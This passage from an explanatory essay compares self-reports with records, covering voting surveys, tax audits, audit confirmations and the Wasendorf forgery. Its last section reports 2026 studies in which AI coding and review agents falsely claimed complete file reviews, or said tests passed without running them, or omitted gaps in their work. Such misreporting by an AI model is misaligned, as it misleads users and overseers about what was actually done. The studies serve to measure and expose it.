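To see why, suppose that everyone reports their earnings correctly, but 7% of the records belong to strangers with the same range of earnings. Among people whose records are £10,000 above average, 93% have the right record and report £10,000 above average. The other 7% were matched to strangers' records, so their answers average out to the overall mean. The group's mean answer is therefore £9,300 above average, and high earners seem to understate their pay by £700. Likewise, people whose records are £10,000 below average seem to overstate their pay by £700. In general, if a share *m* of the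 records are false matches, each extra pound in the record goes with an average of only 1 − *m* extra pounds in the answers.

Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2020), in *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings*, applied Kapteyn and Ypma's model to 5,971 British employees. In this model, a record shows either the respondent's true earnings or someone else's. An answer is exactly right, contains an ordinary error that may include mean reversion, or contains that error plus an additional one. They estimated how common each combination of record and answer is from the pattern of differences between the two.

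It put false matches at 6% to 7% and found almost no mean reversion in the survey answers. It also estimated that the linked records were less reliable than the survey answers, with a reliability (squared correlation with true earnings) of 0.52, compared with 0.60 to 0.64.

False matches distorted the results more in these data than in the simple example, because the wrong records varied more widely and so made up a larger share of the extremes. By the model's estimates, a person whose record was 10% higher than another's truly earned only about 7.4% more on average. Honest answers would therefore have shown at least as much apparent mean reversion as Bound and Krueger found among American men. That doesn't prove false matches caused their result, since they had social security numbers to match on, while the British researchers had names, postcodes, sex and dates of birth.

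The model itself assumes that researchers can identify in advance which people have both a correct answer and a correct record. Kapteyn and Ypma chose those whose two figures differed by less than 1,000 kronor a year, who made up 14.8% of their sample. Jenkins and Rios-Avila tried fractions from 0.25% to 17%. As the fraction rose, the estimates of false matches and mean reversion barely changed, but the estimated size of people's ordinary errors grew by 44%.

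Some of the "false matches" may not have been strangers. The records that the model put in this group showed typical earnings of about £5,000 a year, compared with about £18,000 for the respondents. Strangers matched by accident would probably not earn so much less. The survey asked for people's latest pay, which the researchers converted to a yearly amount, while the tax record showed what they had earned during the year. For someone who started a job in the last few months of the year, the two figures would differ widely even if both were correct.

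### Treating neither source as the truth

*Estimating Measurement Error in SIPP Annual Job Earnings* (Abowd and Stinson, 2011) lists several reasons why an American tax form may differ from an honest answer. Employers make mistakes. The tax data leave out the health insurance premiums that employees pay before tax, though these are part of the gross pay on a payslip, and include some benefits that few people would think of as wages, such as the use of a company car. When one firm buys another, a worker may receive two forms for the same job, and a researcher who finds only one of them will miss part of the year's pay.

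Abowd and Stinson matched survey answers from the 1990s to tax forms, job by job, for nearly 134,000 people. The tax figures were higher on average in every group, and the gap was widest among the most educated men. White men with a graduate degree reported average earnings of about $44,000 from a job, while the tax forms showed almost $59,000. For white men who had not finished high school, the figures were about $12,000 and $14,000. Highly paid people may understate their pay more, but they are also more likely to receive benefits that appear only on the tax form.

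The researchers therefore treated both figures as imperfect measures of an amount nobody had observed. The published version of the study, *Estimating Measurement Error in Annual Job Earnings* (Abowd and Stinson, 2013), defines the true value as a weighted average of the two. Suppose a worker reports $40,000 and the tax form shows $50,000. If the form gets all the weight, the worker was wrong by $10,000. If each gets half, true earnings were $45,000 and both were wrong by $5,000. If the worker's answer gets all the weight, the employer was wrong by $10,000.

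The data cannot determine the weights, so researchers have to choose them in advance unless someone has done a truth audit, an independent investigation of what the worker really earned. Earlier economists also made this choice when they gave the record a weight of 100%, but they seldom tested what would happen if they were wrong. Abowd and Stinson's method lets readers see how the verdict on survey answers changes with the weight.

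### Starting with the record's error rate

Before calling any answer false, a researcher should state how often the record is wrong. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the researcher can then calculate how many mismatches would occur if everybody told the truth. Let *u* be the share of people who used a drug, *p* the share of non-users who wrongly test positive, and *q* the share of users whom the test misses. If everyone answered honestly, *p*(1 − *u*) of the sample would deny use but test positive, and *qu* would report use but test negative. Only mismatches beyond those shares are evidence of false answers.

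Harrison reports that the urine test in the arrestee study wrongly identified cocaine, opiates or marijuana in 2.1% to 2.5% of samples without the drug. At that rate, false positives could account for at most 2.5 of every 100 arrestees, but about 21.5 of every 100 denied cocaine use and tested positive for it. Faulty tests therefore explain little of the mismatch. Some of these people may have used cocaine slightly more than three days earlier, but most had almost certainly used it recently.

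The case against opiate users is much weaker. Only about 3.5 of every 100 arrestees denied using opiates and tested positive, and false positives alone could account for two or more of them. In a later study of samples mainly from workplaces, a more exact laboratory method confirmed 95% to 96% of positive results for cocaine and marijuana, but only 53% to 55% of those for opiates. (The proportion would be higher among arrestees, more of whom use opiates.)

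For marijuana, the test's misses matter more. About 8.4 of every 100 arrestees said they had used it but tested negative. The highest miss rate in the Justice Department's comparison was 41%. At that rate, if all 17.7 who reported use were telling the truth, about seven would still test negative, so test errors could explain nearly all of these apparent false claims.

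## Whether the prospect of a check makes reports more accurate

Researchers can also tell people in advance that someone will check their answers. A nonvoter who planned to lie can then tell the truth instead. A nonvoter who sincerely remembers voting has no reason to change their answer, unless the warning makes them think harder and realise their mistake. Someone who voted, but whose record the researchers will fail to find, should say yes with or without the warning.

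If many false claims of voting disappear when people hear about the check, the people making them probably knew, or at least suspected, that they hadn't voted. A warning is also easier to follow than the secret-answer techniques because it adds only a few sentences to an ordinary question.

### Warning people about the voter file

In *Experiments to Reduce the Over-Reporting of Voting*, Hanmer, Banks and White tested such a warning in an online survey of 2,517 Americans that began the day after the November 2010 congressional elections. They randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question, all based on the ANES wording with its face-saving answers.

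The standard version added nothing. The hint version mentioned that people who say they voted sometimes did not. The warning version explained that public records show who voted, though not for whom, and that researchers would check answers against those records. Catalist later looked up whether the respondents had voted.

| | Standard | Hint | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded nonvoters who said they voted | 24.8% | about 20% | 17.2% |
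| False claims, as a share of all respondents | 11.8% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Denials by recorded voters, as a share of all respondents | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Answers that agreed with the record | 85.5% | 87.1% | 89.6% |

The warning cut false claims of voting among recorded nonvoters by 7.6 points, or almost a third, and more answers agreed with the records overall. The drop came from nonvoters rather than from real voters who became nervous and said no, since recorded voters denied voting about as rarely with the warning as without it. In that respect the warning did better than the list experiments in New Zealand and London, which made some voters look like nonvoters.

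Missed matches can't easily explain the result. Catalist didn't know which question each person had heard, so missed matches should have been spread evenly across the three groups. When Hanmer and colleagues looked only at people Catalist identified as registered, the drop was again 7.6 points, although it was just short of statistical significance in this smaller sample.

Missed matches would, if anything, make the effect look smaller than it was. If 10 of every 100 apparent nonvoters had really voted, and said so whichever question they heard, false claims would have fallen from 14.8 to 7.2 per hundred, a drop of about half instead of a third.

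It is harder to say whether the people who changed their answers would otherwise have lied. Hanmer and colleagues argue that, after the warning, a nonvoter must either admit not voting or lie about it, and that most people would be more ashamed of lying. They think the warning works even online, where no interviewer is listening, because people don't want to see themselves as liars. But they point out that someone who is unsure may search their memory more thoroughly after hearing about the records.

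The warning may also change how people understand the question. After a sentence about official records of who voted in November, people probably find it hard to hear "Did you vote?" as a question about what sort of citizen they are.

The hint encouraged people to be careful without promising a check, so it could have helped separate these explanations. It lowered false claims by 4.8 points, and the warning lowered them by about three points more, but either difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the prospect of being caught did more than a reminder to take care.

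The timing of the interviews makes lying a more likely explanation than forgetting. They all took place within 16 days of the election, when few people should need to think longer to remember whether they voted. And when Prior asked people to think again about how often they watched the news, which is much harder to remember, few changed their answers.

*Validating the "Genuine Pipeline" to Limit Social Desirability Bias in Survey Estimates* (DeBell, Hillygus and colleagues, 2024) reports four more experiments. In the 2020 American National Election Study, telling people that researchers could check whether they had voted lowered reported turnout by 5.7 points, more than half of the estimated overreporting. In a survey where 20 of every 100 respondents hadn't voted, a drop of that size would mean that more than a quarter of the nonvoters had changed their answer.

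Here too, a comparison with voting records confirmed that the warning reduced overreporting. The comparison was needed because reported turnout could fall if some people who had voted said they hadn't. Reported turnout also fell by four points in two samples of volunteers. The warning had no effect in a third, made up of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

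The American National Election Studies used the warning again in 2024, according to the University of Maryland. Anyone comparing its turnout figures over time now has to allow for the change in wording, because a lower figure may mean only that fewer nonvoters claimed to have voted.

### Real and pretended checks

Psychologists had tried a similar idea long before, usually without a real check. In 1971 Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described the "bogus pipeline", in which researchers falsely convince people that a lie detector or some other method can reveal the truth. Studies of smoking, drug use and sexual behaviour have used this technique. In a 2007 review that Hanmer and colleagues cite, Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan found that people who believed in such a check were more likely to admit to the behaviour, and no more likely to refuse to answer.

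The warnings about voter files are real, because the records exist and researchers do check them. Hanmer and colleagues call this an "actual pipeline", and DeBell and colleagues call it a "genuine" one. The records let researchers see whether the people who changed their answers were the ones whose answers had been false. When researchers only pretend to check, they may have nothing to compare the answers with. They take an increase in people admitting to smoking as a sign of greater honesty, the same inference that proved unsafe for the randomized response technique.

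A real check is also easier to defend ethically. Hanmer and colleagues note that a survey could use their wording without checking the voter file, since respondents wouldn't know. For researchers who object to deceiving people, they suggest checking a random sample of respondents, which costs less than checking everyone and keeps the wording true.

### Audits and letters in Denmark

Unlike a survey answer about voting, a tax return is a self-report with money at stake and penalties for lying. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

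The first round of audits found almost no evasion in income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the tax authorities, but substantial evasion in income that no third party had reported. Third parties reported most income, so the overall rate of evasion was modest.

Both an audit the year before and the letters changed how much income people reported, but only for income that nobody else reported. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that announcing a high chance of an audit brought in substantial extra revenue.

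Kleven and colleagues explain these results with the standard economic model of tax evasion, in which people weigh what they would save against the risk of being caught. Their addition is to let that risk depend on the type of income. Suppose a man owes $300 in tax on a cash job and would have to pay the $300 plus a $300 penalty if auditors found out. (The numbers are invented.)

| Chance of being caught | Average gain from hiding the income |
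|---|---|
| 5%, with no letter | $270 |
| 50%, after a letter | $0 |
| Nearly 100%, if the customer also reports the payment | a loss of almost $300 |

A letter warning a man of a check can change what he reports about a cash job, but not about his wages, because he was already reporting those in full.

The letters are better evidence of deliberate misreporting than the audits are. Someone who is audited may learn which income is taxable, and so make fewer honest mistakes the next year. People learn much less from a letter that only threatens an audit, though it might prompt a careless person to recheck their receipts.

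Tax rates also suggest that some of the underreporting was deliberate. The Danish income tax had large kinks, which are income levels where the rate on further earnings jumped. By comparing people around these points, the researchers estimated that a higher rate led to more evasion of self-reported income. People have no obvious reason to become more forgetful when the tax rate rises. But the effect was small compared with the lawful ways people reduced their taxable income, so it doesn't show how much of the underreporting was deliberate.

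### American tax returns by type of income

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, sees the same contrast. The IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) gives these rates of misreporting, based on returns for 2014 to 2016:

| Type of income | Net share misreported |
|---|---|
| Reported by a third party, who also withholds tax, such as wages | 1% |
| Reported by a third party, without withholding | 6% |
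| Little or no third-party reporting, such as the profits of many small businesses | 55% |

These are shares of money, not of people. The IRS adds up all the income that taxpayers left out, subtracts any they overstated, and divides by what they should have reported. If a group of shopkeepers should have reported $500,000 in total but left out $300,000 and overstated other income by $25,000, the rate would be 275,000/500,000, or 55%. It would be the same whether every shopkeeper left out about half of their income or about half the shopkeepers left out all of theirs.

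The highest rate, 55%, is also the least certain. Auditors don't find all hidden income, especially when there is no third-party report to compare with the return, so the 55% includes income they missed, which the IRS estimates with a statistical model.

No newer rates exist. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, the update due in autumn 2025 is still delayed. In its projections for tax year 2022, the IRS (2024) assumed that people were still behaving as they had in 2014 to 2016. Those projections put the shortfall from underreported individual income tax at $381 billion. According to *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, 47% of this shortfall comes from income with little or no third-party reporting.

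Employees report their wages honestly partly because third-party reporting makes it easy, not only because the government already knows what they earn. An American employee receives a form showing the year's wages and can copy the figure, while a self-employed plumber has to add up a year of jobs and expenses. Some of the gap between 1% and 55% must be due to this difference in difficulty, and some to differences between the people who choose each kind of work. The Danish letters avoid both problems because they changed only the risk of an audit, for people chosen at random.

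The IRS rates also don't distinguish fraud from error. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has estimated fraud separately, defining it as wilful misrepresentation. Its report *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts the loss at between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. The projected gap between tax owed and tax paid on time was $696 billion in 2022, of which $539 billion came from understated returns. These figures aren't fully comparable with GAO's estimate, which includes activity that people hide from the government altogether. The width of GAO's range shows how hard it is to tell fraud from error, even after an audit.

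### Why some false reports survive a warning

With the warning, 17% of recorded nonvoters in the 2010 survey still said they had voted. Some were probably real voters whose records Catalist had missed. Others may have sincerely believed they had voted, not read the warning, or doubted that anyone would look them up. The experiment can't show how many people belong in each group. A warning can also lead people to correct honest mistakes, and it can fail to deter determined liars. The drop of almost a third therefore isn't an estimate of how much overreporting is deliberate.

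People sometimes misreport even when they know a check is coming. The methadone patients in the trial that Harrison and Hughes describe almost certainly knew their urine would be tested, yet they reported cocaine use far less often than they tested positive. Traces from earlier use explain only part of the gap. Some patients may have cared more about what they admitted on paper than about a test result they couldn't control.

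A warning should have no effect on people who doubt that the checker can find their records. This may be why it failed on Mechanical Turk, where researchers usually know workers by an account number rather than a name, so workers might reasonably doubt that a researcher could find them in a voter file. DeBell and colleagues tested whether the warning's effect varied with traits such as political knowledge, but the results were inconclusive, so this explanation remains a guess.

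The Danish results suggest that people report more accurately when they expect evidence outside their control to turn up, even if they don't know of a particular record. The letters worked on income that no employer or bank had reported. The taxpayers presumably thought an auditor would find something else, such as a bank deposit or a customer's receipt.

### Why auditors write to the bank

Company auditors have to assume that some of the people they question are lying. At the end of an audit, a company's managers sign a letter stating, among other things, that they have given the auditor all relevant information and recorded every transaction. Under International Standard on Auditing 580, which auditors in many countries follow, this letter is necessary evidence but never sufficient on its own for any matter it covers. The auditor must still carry out other tests, even if the letter seems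 reliable. Under the American standard on management representations, too, such statements are no substitute for the auditor's own work.

The letter and the accounts come from the same people. A manager who has invented a bank balance will also sign a statement that it exists, so the signature adds almost nothing to the evidence. But the letter makes managers responsible for what they say, which may discourage a false statement or remind an honest manager of a forgotten debt, much as a warning does in a survey. It can also cover matters that only managers know, such as whether they intend to sell a factory.

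A company's bank knows how much the company has on deposit, and its customers know how much they owe, so auditors ask them. In 1939, American auditors made writing to customers standard practice, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have reported about $19 million of stock and customer debts that didn't exist.

International Standard on Auditing 505 sets out how auditors should confirm a company's figures with outsiders such as its customers. The auditor, not the company, decides whom to ask, checks the address, sends the request and receives the reply directly. If no reply comes, the auditor has to look for other evidence. Some requests ask customers to reply only if they disagree with the figure, but these give weaker evidence because a customer who never opened the letter looks the same as one who agrees.

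Each of these steps blocks one way the company could answer its own auditor. One of them failed at Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa that later collapsed. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, stole customers' money for almost twenty years while auditors and regulators regularly asked the bank to confirm the balance.

Wasendorf confessed in writing that he made sure only he saw the real bank statements, and that he forged copies for his accounting department with a scanner and ordinary office software. When auditors began posting confirmation forms to the bank, he rented a post office box and printed its address on the forged statements as the bank's. The auditors sent their forms there, and Wasendorf typed in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and posted them back.

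The auditors had asked for outside evidence, but they took the bank's address from a document the company gave them. The replies were Wasendorf's own reports under the bank's name, so they agreed with his accounts.

In 2012 the National Futures Association, the industry body that supervised the firm, began sending its requests straight to the bank through an electronic system. Wasendorf could no longer intercept them, and he confessed that July. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, alleged in its complaint that the firm had claimed to hold more than $220 million of customers' money when it held about $5 million. Wasendorf had always known that someone would check his figures, but he became afraid of the check only when he could no longer control the reply.

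## What AI agents say they did and what their logs show

Wasendorf kept up his fraud by writing the bank's replies himself. An AI agent normally can't fake its records this way, because it does not write its own log. In 2026 several groups compared agents' reports with their logs and found false claims and large gaps in what agents told their users. Others tested a looser kind of self-report by asking AI models how they usually behave.

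### Reviews that skipped files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on OverclaimBench, a set of tasks in which the agent had to review a large collection of files and write a one-page brief. The researchers had planted serious defects in some of the files.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
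| Check the security of a company's computing infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments program is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

Eight of the models were commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each running in its maker's own coding tool. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code. The instructions asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review and did not encourage it to exaggerate. Even the largest collection of files was small enough for each commercial model to take in at once. Every model did every task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

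A file counted as opened if a tool returned at least one line from it that appeared in no other file, so an agent could pass the test by reading only the top of each file. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). Another AI model then classified what each of these agents had told its user.

| What the agent told the user | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
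| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Some reports were true but incomplete. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly told its user that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 files of the payments program, but did not say that it had opened only 136 of them. Other agents were candid about what they had not read. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line, and named 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

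The 52.8% corresponds to the share of recorded nonvoters who say they voted. But a user who reads a claim of completeness needs to know how often such claims are false. Smyth and colleagues did not classify the reports of agents that had opened everything, but their figures give a minimum for this share. If all 366 of those agents claimed a complete review, 409 of 775 such claims (53%) were false. If fewer did, the share was higher. Among people who said they had voted in 2008, the corresponding figure was 19.4%.

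Models differed in how they misled their users. These are the results for six of the 12, as shares of each model's incomplete reviews:

| Model | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Grok-4.6 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
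| Qwen3.8-27B | 74% | 9% | 18% |

xAI's Grok-4.6 had by far the lowest rate of false claims, but when omissions are also counted, it misled users in 76% of its incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest combined rate of the 12 models, at 59%.

Because the test was so lenient, it missed some exaggeration. In 18% of the runs in which the agent opened every file, it saw less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs but had seen only 57% of their lines. The researchers did not count this as a false claim because the model had opened every file.

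Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, using large collections with scattered evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and an agent with only a few files to read may behave differently. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

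AI models made false claims of this kind before the benchmark existed. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to take actions it never took. OpenAI later reported reducing the problem by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after that work, still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 45%. These results don't prove that the training failed, because nobody ran o3 on the same tasks for comparison. The benchmark also differs from the impossible tasks used in training, since reviewing 240 proofs is tedious but possible.

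### What the false claims concealed

A false claim to have read everything would matter less if the agent had skipped only unimportant files. The researchers could check this using the planted defects.

| Type of run | Planted defects the agent missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Incomplete, left the gap unmentioned | 42% |
| Incomplete, claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 77% |

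Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The obvious reason is that they had not seen the evidence. When an agent had seen all the lines needed to identify a defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time, compared with less than 2% otherwise. In one review of the payments program, Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 files and that this was "not a sample", but it had not opened 46 of them, and one of those contained the only defect it missed.

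Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because admissions were especially common in the proof review, where defects were hard to spot even for agents that read the proofs. Agents that reported honestly therefore didn't do better work, but their reports showed users where to look next. A user told that 113 proofs remain unread can ask for those to be reviewed, but would have no reason to ask if told that the review was complete.

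### Giving part of the work to subagents

An agent can also delegate some of its reading to subagents, other AI agents that do part of the task and report back. In the main experiment, agents could choose whether to delegate. Smyth and colleagues then ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models another 1,200 times, requiring delegation in half of the runs and forbidding it in the rest.

| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
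|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Of these, agent claimed a complete review | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Of these, agent claimed a complete review or left the gap unmentioned | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation clearly improved the work. The bottom row compares different sets of runs, so the apparent drop in honesty may not mean that delegation made agents less honest. Delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and the reviews that remained incomplete may have been those where an agent was least likely to notice or mention a gap. As a share of all 600 runs, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 30%, which is the change that would matter most to a user choosing whether to allow subagents.

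Claude Fable 5 left 22 reviews incomplete when it had to delegate and admitted the gap in none of them, compared with about a third of its incomplete reviews when it had to work alone.

### False claims in everyday coding

Benchmarks show what agents do on tasks that researchers choose. To see how agents report on ordinary work, several groups have used SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that software developers agreed to share from their sessions with coding agents.

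In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of these sessions and compared one report from each with the log that preceded it. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support, and 100 contained two or more.

This is close to the 36% of all OverclaimBench runs in which agents falsely claimed a complete review, but the two figures measure different things. Smyth and colleagues counted only false claims to have read files, while Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported statement about the work, including claims that a repair had succeeded or that a particular fault had caused a crash.

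Most of the false claims that developers notice seem to overstate what the agent's work achieved rather than invent actions. Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded were wrong. Only 13 misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what an action had changed, while 235 overstated what the agent's work had achieved. For example, one agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had taken all of these actions, but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong copy of the project, so the developer's request was still unfulfilled.

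Invented actions are probably more common than 13 in 339, because these cases were found only when a user noticed something wrong. A developer will complain if a program still crashes, but will see no sign that the agent skipped a test that would have passed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) gives examples of this less visible kind from the same collection. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another said it had opened a request to merge its changes, but its log showed no command that would have done so.

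The largest study of real sessions has the same limit. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. They found 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.6% of the episodes. Because this is a share of corrections and objections, we can't tell from it how many sessions or reports contained a false claim.

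Between February 2025 and April 2026, these episodes became less frequent overall, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. That share can grow even when the number of false reports falls. For example, if false reports account for 20 of 100 episodes in one month and 18 of 80 in a later month, their share rises from 20% to 22.5%. The trend may only mean that agents improved faster at coding than at describing their work.

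Complaints gathered in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) give a lower figure for a narrower problem. About 10% of them, or 679, concerned agents that misstated the actions they had performed. (More than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions come from SWE-chat, so their study and the other two that used it are not independent. Developers who publish their logs may also use agents differently from those who work on private software.)

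Errors in agents' reports usually make the agents look better. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents had to build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or only partial success turned out to be wrong. The numbers are small, but the pattern resembles the one among voters, since people who voted almost never say they didn't. In one exception, an agent reported that two tests had stayed at zero in every round, although its own records showed that one of them had reached 36.

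### What the reports leave out

An agent can also leave users uninformed without claiming anything false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing almost 356,000 tool calls. In the 5,115 sessions where they could compare a report with a log, the average report covered 9.4% of the agent's actions.

They also gave the reports to an AI model and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent must have taken, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. The average score was 0.20, on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 a complete failure. Someone who reads only the report therefore learns little about how the agent did the work.

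Neither result shows that agents hide things. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report could cover at most 7% of a typical log. A claim such as "I fixed the login page" might accurately sum up twenty actions and still count as mentioning only one.

They also used only the last message of each session as the report. Developers often make several requests in a session, and a last message that covers only the final request will seem to omit everything before it. A better measure of harmful omission would count the unreported actions a user would want to know about, such as deleting a file or skipping a test.

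Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions that went badly. When a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the report had omitted 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions, after adjusting for the length of the session and the report. Agents seem to write short reports whether the work goes well or badly, and don't seem to leave out much more when they have something to hide.

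### Reports that drift toward the plan

Many agents announce a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used these plans to ask whether a report follows what the agent did or what it had said it would do. They sorted the steps in the plan, the log and the report into six types, including reading, writing and running commands, and kept them in order. They then calculated

drift = LCS(report, plan)/|report| − LCS(report, log)/|report|,

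where |report| is the number of steps in the report. LCS stands for "longest common subsequence", the largest number of steps that appear in both lists in the same order, even if other steps come between them. The result is positive when the report is closer to the plan and negative when it is closer to the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports doing all three. All three reported steps are in the plan, but only two are in the log, so drift is 3/3 − 2/3, or +0.33. If the agent had left the tests out of its report, both fractions would be 2/2 and drift would be zero.

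Median drift across 2,327 sessions was exactly zero, so reports did not generally lean toward the plan. But drift rose as the work departed from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The typical report was closer to the log when agents did everything they had planned in the planned order, and closer to the plan when they departed furthest from it. Adjusting for the lengths of the three lists hardly changed the relationship.

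Part of the relationship follows from the definition of drift. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so drift cannot be positive, whatever the agent writes. Drift can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, so some increase was inevitable. The better evidence is that drift was usually positive in the sessions with the largest departures, although the formula does not require it to be.

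Nor is drift a count of false claims. An agent that ran a command before editing a file, but had planned to do these in the opposite order, can report both actions truthfully and still get a positive score by listing them as planned. Because the method compares only types of step, it also can't distinguish running the tests from running some other command. (The researchers did try to estimate the share of unsupported claims, but their method for matching claims to the log failed a check by hand.)

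The finding nonetheless resembles one explanation of why people overreport voting, that those who planned to vote misremember the plan as having voted. When an agent writes its report, the text it works from often still contains its plan alongside the record of what it did.

### Asking models what they usually do

A report on a finished task describes particular actions, so one log can be enough to show that it is wrong. People choosing an AI model may want to know about its general habits, such as whether it tends to ask questions before starting or to search the web. They could ask the model, much as pollsters ask people how often they watch the news. To check the answer, researchers have to work out what the model usually does by observing it in many sessions.

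Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, recorded 23 kinds of behaviour in 18 models as each worked through 86 everyday tasks three times with a simulated user. They noted, for instance, whether the agent stated its assumptions and what it did when the user's requirements conflicted. They then asked 14 of the models multiple-choice questions about the same behaviours. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

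On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the questions, compared with 33.3% expected from random choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did best, with matches on 16 of 23 questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 8, about as many as expected from guessing.

Some of these mismatches may be errors in the record, since another AI model classified the behaviour and agreed with human judges in about 84% of the cases they checked. But the estimate of each model's usual behaviour came from 258 runs, so occasional classification errors should rarely have changed the result. The measure also gives no credit for near misses. If a model asks questions first in 51% of runs and not at all in 49%, the answer "not at all" counts as completely wrong.

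These mismatches are errors in how models describe themselves, not evidence that a model will misreport a task it has just finished. An agent writing such a report usually has the results of its tool calls in its context, while a model answering a questionnaire has no record of its earlier sessions unless someone supplies one.

### When a questionnaire predicts behaviour

The wording of the questions may also cause some of the mismatch between what AI models say and what they do. Many researchers have given models the Big Five, a personality questionnaire that measures broad traits such as agreeableness, but such traits predict specific actions poorly even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the Big Five with questions about one specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular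 game.

They tested 11 models on four tasks, which measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (going along with others' wrong answers), honesty about confidence, and bias in associating words with social groups. In half of the trials, the model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. In the other half, it used separate conversations. The table gives the correlation between the model's answers to the specific questions and its behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

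| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Bias in word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted the first three behaviours about as well as answers to similar questions do for people. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing on those tasks, with correlations no higher than 0.07.

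For sycophancy, the models' answers no longer matched their behaviour when the questionnaire and the behavioural test were in separate conversations. The models answered the questions similarly in both settings but behaved differently. In the shared conversation, answering the questions first had apparently helped to produce the behaviour that the answers seemed to predict. Election surveys have a milder version of this problem, since being interviewed before the 2012 election prompted some Americans to vote.

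In word associations, the more firmly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its responses were, whether or not it could see what it had said. A user who believed these statements would have done worse than one who ignored them.

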